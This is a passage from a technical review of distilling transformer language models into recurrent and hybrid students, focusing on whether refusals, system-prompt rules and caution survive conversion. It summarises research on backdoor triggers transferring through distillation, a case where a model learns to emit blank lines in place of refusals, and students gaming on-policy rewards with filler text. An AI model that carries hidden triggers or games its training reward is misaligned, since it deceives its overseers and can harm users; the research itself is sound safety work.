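| GSM8K (school mathematics) | not reported | 90.2 / 17.4 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | not reported | 85.4 / 31.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | not reported | 71.4 / 46.6 |

One possible reason for the gap is that ranking ignores any answer outside the list. Suppose a student gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong answers 1%. It passes the ranking test, but when generating freely it would write something outside the list 95% of the time.

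Mistakes also build up as the student writes, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. If it made a fatal mistake at 1% of tokens, only 13% of its 200-token solutions would avoid one. In most conversions, the student trains on finished text written by people or by another model, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own errors.

Weak recall probably adds to the problem, because solving a word problem requires the model to refer back to the numbers in the question and to its own earlier steps. But the comparison doesn't isolate recall as the cause, and Kostelec and colleagues' other experiments show that training alone can produce a similar gap. They trained the same hybrid on the same instruction data, once to predict the written answers and once to match the teacher's probabilities. On HellaSwag, the student trained to predict the written answers was 1.1 points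 ahead in ranking but 8.1 points behind in writing. Its IFEval score was 31.2, compared with 49.0 for the other student. The size of the state can't explain these differences, because both students had the same architecture.

### Losses that an average can hide

Moudgil and colleagues' Mamba student nearly matched its teacher in perplexity but fell furthest behind on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The student got 32.74% right and its teacher got 42.07%. Moudgil and colleagues attribute the gap to replacing attention, because the missing word appears earlier in about 80% of the passages. A model that can look back at earlier text has a large advantage on those words, but they make up too little of ordinary text to affect average perplexity much.

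Models that process images can lose detail in a similar way. In *HEED*, Liang and Jha (2026) converted Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct into a hybrid with three Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. After standard distillation, the student stayed within about two points of its teacher on visual reasoning, but its score for reading text in images fell from 63.8 to 50.5, and it could misread the digits on a receipt that it had correctly recognized as a receipt.

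They traced much of this to a small number of image patches. Most of a high-resolution image is background, and the standard loss gives every patch equal weight. The student's internal activity differed from the teacher's 3.6 times as much on the most distinctive tenth of patches as on the least distinctive. Hiding the distinctive patches from the teacher also did 3.5 times as much damage to its answers.

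HEED therefore gives distinctive patches more weight while the new layers learn to match the teacher:

w(p) ∝ exp(ρ(p) / 0.5)

Here ρ measures how much patch p differs from its neighbors, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the most distinctive patch counts about 7.4 times as much as the least distinctive. This weighting raised the text-reading score to 59.2. After the same SFT and DPO, the score rose to 63.9, level with the teacher, while the student from standard distillation reached only 57.6. This suggests that later training may not repair everything lost in conversion.

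A rule in a long prompt, like the digits on a receipt, can matter despite its small size. A 15-token rule makes up less than 0.4% of a 4,000-token conversation and may affect only one reply. Giving more weight to such rules, and to the replies that depend on them, might help a student retain them, but Liang and Jha tested this kind of weighting only on images.

### Rules at the start of a long conversation

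A system prompt contains instructions that a developer or business places before the user's first message. Suppose a bank's 3,000-token system prompt includes a rule never to recommend individual shares, and forty messages later a customer asks which shares to buy. The student's tendency to follow such instructions comes from its weights, but the rule itself exists only in the conversation. If the student can't recall the rule, it can't obey it, and a reader could easily mistake this failure for a change in disposition.

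An attention layer can search for the rule after the question arrives, but a recurrent layer has to set how strongly it stores the rule before there is any sign of whether shares will come up. If a stored item fades by half every 1,000 tokens, about a thousandth remains after 10,000. Layers can learn to forget much more slowly, but then they have to keep more stored items distinct from one another.

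*ProSG* (2023) calls this problem in recurrent language models prompt forgetting. In one example, the prompt requests a story about Tom with a tragic ending. After writing a long passage, the model may forget the requested ending and write a happy one. The paper proposes calculating an adjustment from the prompt and applying it while the model writes, so that remembering the instruction doesn't depend only on the model's state.

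A prompt's influence also fades with distance in transformers. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, put the same text after two different prompts and measured how much the model's internal activity still differed. In trained transformers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt, so 20 to 28% of it remained at ten times the distance. The prompt was still fully available to attention, but attention was spread over more and more other text. A converted student therefore starts from a teacher in which the influence of early instructions already weakens with distance.

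A model can also recall a rule but fail to follow it. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could repeat its earlier instructions with high accuracy but often failed to follow them. In a privacy task, a model told to keep information secret focused on a newer request for detail and revealed it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes the same problem in long dialogues, where a model can state a constraint it no longer follows. If a converted student breaks a rule, asking it to repeat the rule helps show whether it has lost the information or is failing to apply it.

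Repeating the rule can help in either case. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three chat models followed formatting instructions less reliably when the prompt also gave them another task. Ending the prompt with a sentence telling the models to remember the instructions above raised compliance from 67–87% to 90–100%. That sentence didn't restate the instructions, so it may not be enough for a recurrent model that has lost them. Repeating the full rule near the end of the conversation would put it back into the model's state.

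### Keeping the heads and layers that retrieve

The most economical repair is to keep only the attention heads that retrieval depends on. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The method switches off each of the teacher's 512 heads in turn, measures how much worse the teacher gets at looking up stored pairs, and keeps the heads that matter most. Recurrent heads replace the rest. The first two columns of scores give the student's average as a percentage of the teacher's:

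| Attention heads kept | Knowledge benchmarks | Retrieval-heavy benchmarks | Accuracy at looking up pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4% | 49.2% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 100.1% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 101.3% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 101.9% | 95.8% | 99.3% |
| 512 (all) | 103.0% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

Keeping ten heads, or 2% of the total, recovered most of what the purely recurrent student had lost. Keeping whole layers at regular intervals used 128 heads and gave between 89.3% and 98.3% on the retrieval-heavy benchmarks, depending on where the spacing started. The experiments covered only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and no benchmark tested instruction following. The heads chosen for looking up pairs may differ from those that connect a rule to a later request.

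Carefully choosing which whole attention layers to keep improves recall in larger models. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) converted Qwen3-8B into hybrids that kept half of its attention layers. Like HALO, it measures what each layer contributes and keeps the most important ones. On a recall test at 128,000 tokens, these hybrids averaged 89% of the score of a transformer with the same training, compared with 41% for hybrids with evenly spaced attention layers.

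On IFEval, however, the two kinds of hybrid scored 74.9 and 75.2, and the transformer scored 77.8. IFEval tests instructions about format, length and the like in short prompts, so a model can do well on it without much long-range recall. A good IFEval score is therefore weak evidence that a hybrid will follow a rule from 100,000 tokens earlier. The result also makes it less likely that poor long-range recall caused most of QRWKV6's drop on the same benchmark.

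Having some attention layers rather than none can still help a model follow short instructions. Kostelec and colleagues converted Qwen3-0.6B into two students and trained them the same way. The student with no attention layers scored 34.7 on IFEval and the one with seven scored 46.7, compared with 57.1 for the teacher.

### Training on instructions and on longer texts

The choice of instruction data also made a large difference. Kostelec and colleagues tried six datasets with the same student and the same number of tokens, and the average score on six written benchmarks ranged from 26.2 to 46.9. The best dataset contained answers written by Qwen3 models, the teacher's own family. Tripling the training on it from 250 million to 750 million tokens particularly helped instruction following, raising the IFEval score from 44.7 to 49.0, although some other scores fell.

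This training used texts of up to 4,096 tokens and didn't carry over to longer ones. The hybrid kept only 58% of its teacher's accuracy on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained their main hybrids on texts of up to 128,000 tokens before fine-tuning them on instructions. On long-context tasks, the best of their 8-billion-parameter models came within about 3.5% of a transformer with the same fine-tuning, but this took up to 150 billion tokens, far more than most conversions use. A developer who needs a model to keep following its system prompt through long conversations will probably need to do some training at that length, with rules early in the text and replies that depend on them much later.

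## Choosing who writes the training text

The text a student trains on can come from people, as with HALO's web pages, or from the teacher, as in the first stage of *The Mamba in the Llama*. It can also come from the student, as in on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores the text. Off-policy training uses text that the student didn't write.

### How small errors compound

Training on the teacher's finished text gives a student little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. After one mistake, the student is in a situation that the teacher never demonstrated, so it is more likely to make another.

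Suppose a student goes off course at one token in 1,000 and never recovers. The expected number of off-course tokens in an answer of T tokens is

Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ]

where ε is the error rate, here 0.001, and t runs from 1 to T. A 100-token answer has about 5 such tokens on average and a 1,000-token answer has 368. The longer answer has about 75 times as many because an early error spoils everything after it. If the student made errors just as often but recovered after ten tokens, the averages would be about 1 and 10.

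Recurrent layers may make the problem worse. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *On-Policy Attention Linearization* that a mistake also changes the recurrent state, which affects every later prediction. Hybrids trained only on fixed text sometimes began repeating themselves or drifted into unrelated prose during long answers.

If the teacher's answers to dangerous requests always start with a refusal, the student never sees an answer that starts with "Sure" and then refuses. On-policy distillation can train the student on answers that start this way, but this only helps if the teacher would itself go on to refuse. *SafeSteer* (Li, An et al., 2026) notes that the safeguards of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a transformer, are concentrated in the first few tokens of its answers. Once a harmful answer has begun, a teacher like that may give a high probability to the rest of it, and the student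 would learn to continue. A developer can check for this by giving the teacher the openings of harmful answers and seeing how it continues them.

### The algorithm and its costs

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, borrowed the idea from imitation learning, where a learner acts and an expert labels what it should have done. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

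1. Choose a prompt x.
2. With probability λ, have the current student write an answer y. Otherwise, take an answer from a fixed dataset.
3. Run both models over the answer to get their next-token probabilities at each position.
4. Calculate the divergence between the two models at each position and average it over the answer.
5. Adjust the student's weights to reduce that average.

If the student writes all the answers, the loss with forward KL is

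L = E [(1/T) Σₜ D(P(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))]

where P is the teacher, Q is the student and the average E is over prompts and the student's answers. Each update treats the answers as fixed, which makes training cheaper and more stable.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on T5 transformers, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. The students improved 2.1 times as much as with the usual distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. All the students had already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because the method needs a student that writes well enough for the teacher to give useful feedback.

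In October 2025, Thinking Machines published a simpler version based on reverse KL. It looks only at the token the student wrote and gives it a reward:

rₜ = log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log Q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

If the student gave a token it sampled a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the reward is −2.30, and training makes that token less likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher 60%, the reward is +1.10. The average reward over the student's own samples is the negative reverse KL, so an ordinary reinforcement learning program can do the training. The teacher writes nothing and needs only one pass over each text.

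In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The penalties fell mainly on tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The final answer was also wrong but got no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text. Similarly, most of the correction to a harmful answer may have to come from the few tokens where the answer goes wrong.

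On-policy distillation takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites a comparison by the Qwen team, which applied each method to similar models already trained on teacher-written answers. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 and reached 74.4%. In Thinking Machines' own replication, an 8-billion-parameter student went from 60% to 70% using about 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation takes about a ninth as much compute as SFT if the teacher's answers already exist, and about a thirtieth if the teacher has to write them. All these models are transformers, and the tests measured mathematical ability.

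Even a student that had copied its teacher perfectly might drift away from it if SFT on the teacher's written answers continued. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, which should have left it unchanged on average, but its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The likely reason is that each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behavior. Training on one batch changes the model a little, so the remaining answers no longer match what it would write.

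### On-policy distillation into a hybrid

Raje and colleagues tested the method on a change of architecture. They converted two transformers, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL, into hybrids that kept every fourth attention layer and replaced the rest with Gated DeltaNet. Each student trained on a billion tokens of fixed text, first to match the teacher's layers and then to match its next-token probabilities. It then trained on 2 billion tokens of its own writing with reverse KL. The researchers limited its answers to 512 tokens at first and doubled the limit each time the divergence stopped improving, up to 32,000.

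To find out how much the source of the text mattered, they also trained copies of the Qwen3 hybrid on text from other sources. These are the scores after 400 million tokens:

| Who wrote the text | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 87.0 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
| The teacher | 80.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Existing datasets | 78.1 | 17.1 | 15.8 |

The teacher's own text was hardly better than text from existing datasets. But the off-policy runs differed in more than the source of their text. They also followed the earlier stage's recipe, which uses forward KL, so the direction of the divergence may account for part of the gap.

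After the full 2 billion tokens, the Qwen3 hybrid matched its teacher at finding information in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It scored 92.0 on MATH-500, compared with the teacher's 96.4, and 52.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 73.8. It kept only 87% of the teacher's performance on short commonsense tests. After the same amount of on-policy training, hybrids with Mamba-3 layers did about as well in mathematics as those with Gated DeltaNet.

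The method also works at a much larger scale. Raje and colleagues note that NVIDIA used on-policy distillation from several teachers when post-training Nemotron 3 Ultra, a hybrid with 550 billion parameters.

None of the tests on the converted hybrids measured refusal or honesty, and the training prompts were mostly mathematics problems, general instructions and retrieval tasks. But the results show that a hybrid can learn from a transformer's scores on the hybrid's own text, which is necessary for transferring dispositions this way.

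### A teacher that sometimes refuses

Suppose a teacher refuses a borderline request 70% of the time and otherwise complies. A student that can match those odds will learn them under either direction of KL. The directions give different results if the student can't tell apart requests that the teacher treats differently, which could happen if conversion damaged the signal for harm.

Imagine that such a student has to use one refusal rate for two equally common kinds of request, one dangerous and one that only looks risky. The table gives the best rate under each direction for two possible teachers:

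| Teacher refuses dangerous requests | Teacher refuses risky-looking requests | Student's rate, forward KL | Student's rate, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 69.5% | 89.0% |
| 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 11.0% |

Forward KL gives the average of the teacher's two rates, a and b. Reverse KL averages their log-odds instead:

log [q / (1 − q)] = ½ log [a / (1 − a)] + ½ log [b / (1 − b)]

where q is the student's rate. Log-odds become very large near 0% and 100%, so the student mostly follows the teacher's more certain behavior. With the teacher in the top row, reverse KL is safer, because that teacher is nearly certain about dangerous requests. With the teacher in the bottom row, it reduces refusals of dangerous requests from 60% to 11%. A developer who plans to use reverse KL should therefore check how consistently the teacher refuses, as well as whether it usually does.

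A student that has almost stopped refusing also gets little training in how to continue a refusal. If it begins one in only 1 of every 1,000 answers, there is a 77% chance that a batch of 256 answers contains none. The reward for a single token can make complying less likely, but it doesn't show the student what to write instead. Thinking Machines notes that SFT can make new tokens possible, while reverse KL mostly selects among those the student already uses. This is a good reason to start with refusals written by the teacher and switch to the student's text later.

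Uncertainty is also hard to transfer with reverse KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues) found that reverse KL makes the student's answers less varied and gives unstable training signals where the teacher's probabilities are spread out. To address this, they add forward KL. A teacher that divides its probability between "Probably" and "Perhaps" is one such case, so a developer who wants to preserve its caution may need both divergences. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence depends on the task.

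### A test on refusals

SafeSteer is one of the few tests of on-policy distillation on safety behavior. The teacher is the same transformer as the student, but with a refusal direction added to its activations, which makes it refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The student writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. Training then uses reverse KL to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, but only for 50 tokens associated with refusing, to change the rest of its behavior as little as possible.

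Li and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, and averaged it over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Steered teacher | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.87% | 0.07% | 0.91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.59% | 0.00% | 1.48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.26% | 0.00% | 4.06% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.75% | 0.00% | 3.54% |

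The average score on five capability benchmarks changed by less than one point in every model. The Qwen students closed more than two thirds of the gap to their teachers, but Llama-3-8B closed only about 6% of its gap, even though the student and teacher started with identical weights. The Llama models trained with a learning rate ten times lower, which may be part of the reason. None of the benchmarks was designed to measure refusals of harmless requests, which are an obvious risk when the teacher refuses almost everything.

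Li and colleagues also replaced reverse KL with forward KL. The average score on MATH and HumanEval fell in all four models (for example, from 53.8 to 49.5 in Qwen2.5-7B). They conclude that reverse KL is better suited to learning refusals, but this comparison didn't measure attack success and shows only that reverse KL did less damage to mathematics and coding ability.

Choosing the wrong tokens can make a model much easier to attack. When Li and colleagues selected tokens using answers from the unsteered Llama-3-8B, most were paragraph breaks. The trained model added blank lines instead of refusing, and its attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

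A developer could steer an old transformer in the same way and distill it into a hybrid, but nobody has reported trying this. SafeSteer also needs a starting model that can already refuse, so it would not work on a new base model without some safety training first.

### When the tokenizers differ

A tokenizer divides text into tokens. If the student and teacher have different tokenizers, a developer can't compare the two models' token probabilities directly. *SimCT* (2026) distinguishes two obstacles: the models have different vocabularies, and they may also divide the same text at different points. For example, if the teacher divides "unsafe" into "un" and "safe" and the student divides it into "uns" and "afe", the teacher has no probability for "uns" that could serve as a score.

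SFT avoids the problem because the student's tokenizer can divide the teacher's written answers in its own way. Conversion usually avoids it too; Raje and colleagues' hybrids, for example, inherit the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. A new architecture pretrained from scratch can use the old tokenizer, but a developer may want a better one or be using a base model that already has its own.

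Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, line up the two token sequences wherever they reach the same point in the text. This gives the smallest chunks that both models divide into whole tokens. They then share out the teacher's score for each chunk among the student's tokens:

log qᵢ = (L_T / L_S) log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the student's probability for token i, qᵢ is the target, and L_T and L_S are the teacher's and student's total log-probabilities for the chunk. Suppose the student's log-probabilities for "uns" and "afe" are −1.0 and −0.5, and the teacher's total for "unsafe" is −0.9. The ratio L_T/L_S is 0.6, so the target log-probabilities are −0.6 and −0.3 and the rewards are +0.4 and +0.2.

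They used this method to distill Qwen3-8B into a Llama-3.1-8B student, both transformers. The student's average on mathematics, science and coding tests was 35.1 after SFT and 40.7 after on-policy distillation. Two earlier methods for distilling between models with different tokenizers reached 35.7 and 35.9.

Niu and colleagues score only the text the student wrote. Comparing the models' full probabilities requires matching their vocabularies. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) assigns each teacher token to the longest student token that begins the same way. A stricter objective in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the models only where one token from each covers the same text, and only on tokens in both vocabularies. This makes the comparison cleaner, but if the two models divide the opening words of a refusal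 differently, the student could miss the teacher's feedback where it matters most.

### When the teacher scores unfamiliar text

A teacher can give poor feedback on text unlike its own, even when it shares the student's tokenizer. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer start solutions to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The more the student had written, the less confident the teacher was in its next token and the less often it reached the right answer. The teacher stayed much more confident when continuing its own text.

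When the teacher spreads its probability widely, its scores do little to separate good tokens from bad ones. The student then mostly reinforces its own habits and drifts further from the teacher. Increasing the maximum answer length in training from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens improved the results, but they leveled off at about 16,000 and were clearly worse at 39,000. Liu and colleagues partly corrected this by rewarding tokens that left the teacher more confident about the next one.

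Raje and colleagues trained successfully on answers of up to 32,000 tokens, perhaps because their students began as close copies of the teacher and the answers gradually got longer. A separately pretrained hybrid might write text much less familiar to a transformer teacher.

A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily give better feedback. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distilled four transformer teachers into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The strongest, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, produced the worst student, whose accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed near 2%. This teacher tended to reward the student's wrong answers more than its right ones. A smaller teacher trained the same way eventually produced the best student.

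The students also improved their average reward without improving their answers. Suppose 200 tokens of bad reasoning have a total reward of −100, or −0.5 each. Adding 1,800 filler tokens with zero reward raises the average to −0.05. Some students wrote longer and longer answers, and others stopped after a safe opening such as a restatement of the problem. Limiting the size of the rewards prevented both. A similar shortcut could distort dispositions, for example by teaching a student to hedge at length, so developers should monitor answer length during training.

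One way to deal with misleading feedback is to check it against the right answer. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) drop a correct answer if its average reward is negative and a wrong answer if its average reward is positive. This raised the average mathematics score of a Qwen3-4B-Base student from 40.7 to 45.9, and an 8B student improved by a similar amount. For a disposition such as refusal, a safety classifier would have to replace the answer key. The student would then learn the classifier's standards as well as the teacher's.

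A student can improve by training on problems its teacher failed to solve. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares two teachers, using one set of problems that both had solved and another that both had failed. With a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, a Qwen3-1.7B student's average score rose by 13.4 points after training on the solved problems and by 13.7 points after training on the failed ones. With a larger teacher that lacked reinforcement learning, the gains were only 0.2 and 1.2 points.

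Yang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to learning where to keep several lines of reasoning open. To test this, they altered some teachers to be uncertain in the same places as a successful teacher while keeping their own preferences among tokens. Matching the uncertainty alone improved the student. A student can therefore learn a general way of working from a teacher that gets the answers wrong. Unwanted traits can also transfer to the student in on-policy training, as they did with Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher.

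### Reusing the student's early text

On-policy distillation normally has the student write new answers throughout training. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead had the student write one set of answers before training and reused it. The teacher scored this set once, and the training program recalculated the student's probabilities at every step.

Reused text gave better results in 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs. Accuracy improved by up to 13.6 points, and training was up to 11.4 times as fast. Reused text also beat teacher-written text in both pairs where the researchers compared them. In all but one pair, the models were transformers from the Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1-Distill families or their descendants. No pair combined a transformer with a recurrent or hybrid model.

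Reusing text helped more when the models were less alike at the start. Zhao and colleagues listed each model's 64 most likely tokens at every position and measured how many were on both lists. The correlation between this overlap and the advantage of reused text was −0.73. In the least similar pairs, students that kept writing new text tended to produce longer answers that were less and less like the teacher's. The early answers were usually shorter and closer to what the teacher might write.

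Reuse failed when the student was a base model, because its early answers were too poor to learn from. A newly converted hybrid could have the same problem, since its long answers may be repetitive or incoherent. Raje and colleagues did not test reused text, so it isn't clear which approach suits a hybrid best. A developer could first train the hybrid on fixed text until its answers are coherent, then measure its overlap with the teacher. If the overlap is low, the developer could run a short trial with reused text, which would take little compute because the teacher has to score the answers only once. The developer should measure overlap on dangerous requests and uncertain questions as well as on mathematics, since two models can agree closely on one kind of prompt and differ on another.

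## Choosing the prompts, and why rare situations stay undetermined

The developer has to choose the prompts no matter who writes the answers, and a student that agrees perfectly with the teacher on one set of prompts may still behave differently from it on others.

### The underdetermination argument

Let X be the finite set of texts on which training compares the two models. The best possible student matches the teacher on all of them:

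Q(· | x) = P(· | x) for every x in X

For a text z outside X, this condition places no limit on Q(· | z). For any choice of next-token probabilities at z, some function has those probabilities at z and equals the teacher everywhere in X. If z contains a dangerous request, one such function refuses it and another complies, and both have zero training loss.

Students that match the teacher on every training prompt can still differ in ordinary situations. Suppose the teacher operates office software and asks permission before doing anything irreversible. If the only irreversible action in the training prompts is deleting files, a student that learned to ask before irreversible actions and a student that learned to ask only before deleting files will match the teacher equally well. But only the first student will ask before sending a payment.

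D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on ordinary held-out data. They compare such a procedure to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

Training favors whichever of these solutions are easy to reach, which depends on the network's architecture, pretraining and starting weights. A student that resembles its teacher in all three will probably behave much as the teacher does in situations the prompts leave undetermined. In on-policy distillation between transformers, Liu and colleagues found that students wrote tokens with a low probability under the teacher more often when they came from a different model family than when they shared the teacher's base model. A new architecture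 adds another difference, although a converted student starts with much of the teacher's network.

### What a rare situation adds to the loss

Suppose one prompt in a million involves a certain kind of situation, and the student diverges from the teacher there by 5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). This is a very large gap. If the teacher always refuses, it means that the student refuses only 0.67% of the time, since −log 0.0067 is about 5. The situation still adds only

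0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005

to the average loss. A well-trained student might have an average divergence of 0.05, which is 10,000 times as much. Reducing that by 2% through slightly better wording on ordinary prompts would lower the loss 200 times as much as fixing the rare case completely.

The true contribution may be even smaller, because training usually averages the divergence over all the tokens in an answer. If the two models differ only on the first token of a 200-token refusal, the contribution falls to 0.000000025.

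Most likely, the situation won't come up in training at all. The chance that 100,000 randomly chosen prompts contain no example of it is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. It takes about 3 million prompts to have a 95% chance of including one. But a service that handles 100 million requests a day would meet the situation about 100 times a day.

A single example in a batch of 256 prompts would add about 0.02 to the batch's loss, enough to move the weights noticeably toward the teacher's behavior. But 100,000 prompts make 391 such batches, and the other 390 would contain nothing to reinforce the change.

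### How closely students match their teachers

More data doesn't necessarily make the student an exact copy. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, 2021) distilled image classifiers into students with the same architecture, so an exact match was possible. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, student and teacher had the same top answer for fewer than 80% of test images, even with the largest training set. When the teacher was a combination of five networks, the best agreement was 86%.

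Missing data explains only part of the gap. In a simpler version of the experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its training images after 300 passes and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues mainly blame optimization, because training failed to find weights that they knew would match the teacher. Better prompts can't correct a failure to match the teacher on the training data itself.

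Starting close to the teacher did help. Some students started from a weighted average of the teacher's trained weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training ended in a poor solution, but at 37.5%, agreement with the teacher on the training images jumped to nearly 100%. This is encouraging for conversion, although replacing whole attention layers differs from mixing random values into every weight.

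High agreement isn't always evidence that a student copied its teacher, either. Students of an independently trained teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the original teacher's own students did. Two models can agree because both are right or, for dispositions, because almost any assistant would answer an easy request the same way.

Later work supports the main finding. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that when a network taught another of the same kind, their agreement always fell short of 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how well students performed and how closely their reasoning matched the teacher's. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a transformer that learned to fix software from records of Claude's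 work. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, but even its successful attempts shared only about 20% of the teacher's tool-use signatures, a difference that a benchmark counting successful fixes would miss.

Similar models also diverge more in unfamiliar conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and all of them scored about 76% on the ordinary test. On average, two of these models disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Some of the increase comes from difficulty. Disagreement was already 24.5% on ordinary images from the categories that both sets include, and accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, so two models could easily be wrong in different ways. But disagreement also rose for a much stronger classifier, from 9%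 to 25% on the shared categories.

The researchers found similar variation in transformer language models, which relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees depending on the seed. None of these experiments used distillation, but they show how much behavior can vary when the data and architecture stay the same. A new architecture is a much larger change than a new seed.

### Behavior that the prompts leave out

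Distillation can damage a disposition that the prompts never call for. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* describes transformer students that already refused most harmful requests and then trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions, with a larger safety-trained model as the teacher. With the usual chat format, the Llama student's rate of unsafe answers on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 12.2% to 39.8%, and the Gemma student's rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. The teacher probably wasn't the main cause for Gemma, because fine-tuning on the dataset's reference answers without a teacher did similar damage. Without the chat format, the Gemma student's rate rose only to 19.2%.

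Studies of planted faults test a more extreme case, in which the teacher behaves a certain way only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) started with several versions of the transformer Llama 2 that gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. They distilled each into a clean Llama 2 using ordinary instructions, which hardly ever contained the triggers. With the trigger present, the students gave harmful answers less than 6% of the time. In other experiments, the behavior transferred in up to about 60% of cases when the trigger combined words common in the training prompts.

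The type of label also matters. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained transformer teachers to refuse almost every request that contained a trigger, then distilled these teachers into students from the same model family using 3,000 general questions. Students that learned from the teacher's written answers refused 1.3% of triggered requests on average, no more than before distillation. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities refused 31.0% on average and up to 85.5%. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

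Knowledge transferred more easily. When Mansurov and colleagues instead trained the teachers on difficult science questions, distillation on the same general questions raised the students' science scores by about 5 points with either type of label. They suggest that broad knowledge changes a teacher's probabilities at many positions, while a conditional habit barely changes them when the trigger is absent.

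Soft labels can still contain traces of a conditional habit. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher copies of the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when a prompt mentioned a certain kind of name. They trained student copies of the same model only on number sequences. After matching the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 sequences, the students answered in French 23.5% of the time when such a name appeared, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never otherwise. A student that learned from the written numbers alone needed a dataset 50 times as large, and its rate peaked at 17.0%.

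A good disposition that appears only in rare circumstances resembles a triggered behavior, so a student trained on written answers may well lose it if no prompt elicits it. Soft labels make the disposition more likely to transfer, but also any planted fault. Ordinary dispositions may be less fragile than these artificial habits because they probably affect answers in many more situations. But the teachers and students in these experiments were closely related, and a separately pretrained student might learn less from its teacher.

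### Abilities that the teacher no longer shows

Two students can match the same teacher and still differ in what they are able to do. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained two students to match the outputs of a model that had learned only English. One was a small transformer pretrained on English and Korean, and the other started from random weights. Both students' divergence from the teacher fell nearly to zero. When the researchers then trained them on Korean, the pretrained student recovered the language quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

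Lee and colleagues saw the same thing when they suppressed a bilingual model's Korean with standard methods and then distilled the model into a student with random starting weights. The student copied the teacher's English but not the hidden Korean. The researchers also damaged the suppressed model's weights to varying degrees and then repaired the model by distillation. More damage made the Korean harder to recover, but repairing the English then took more training.

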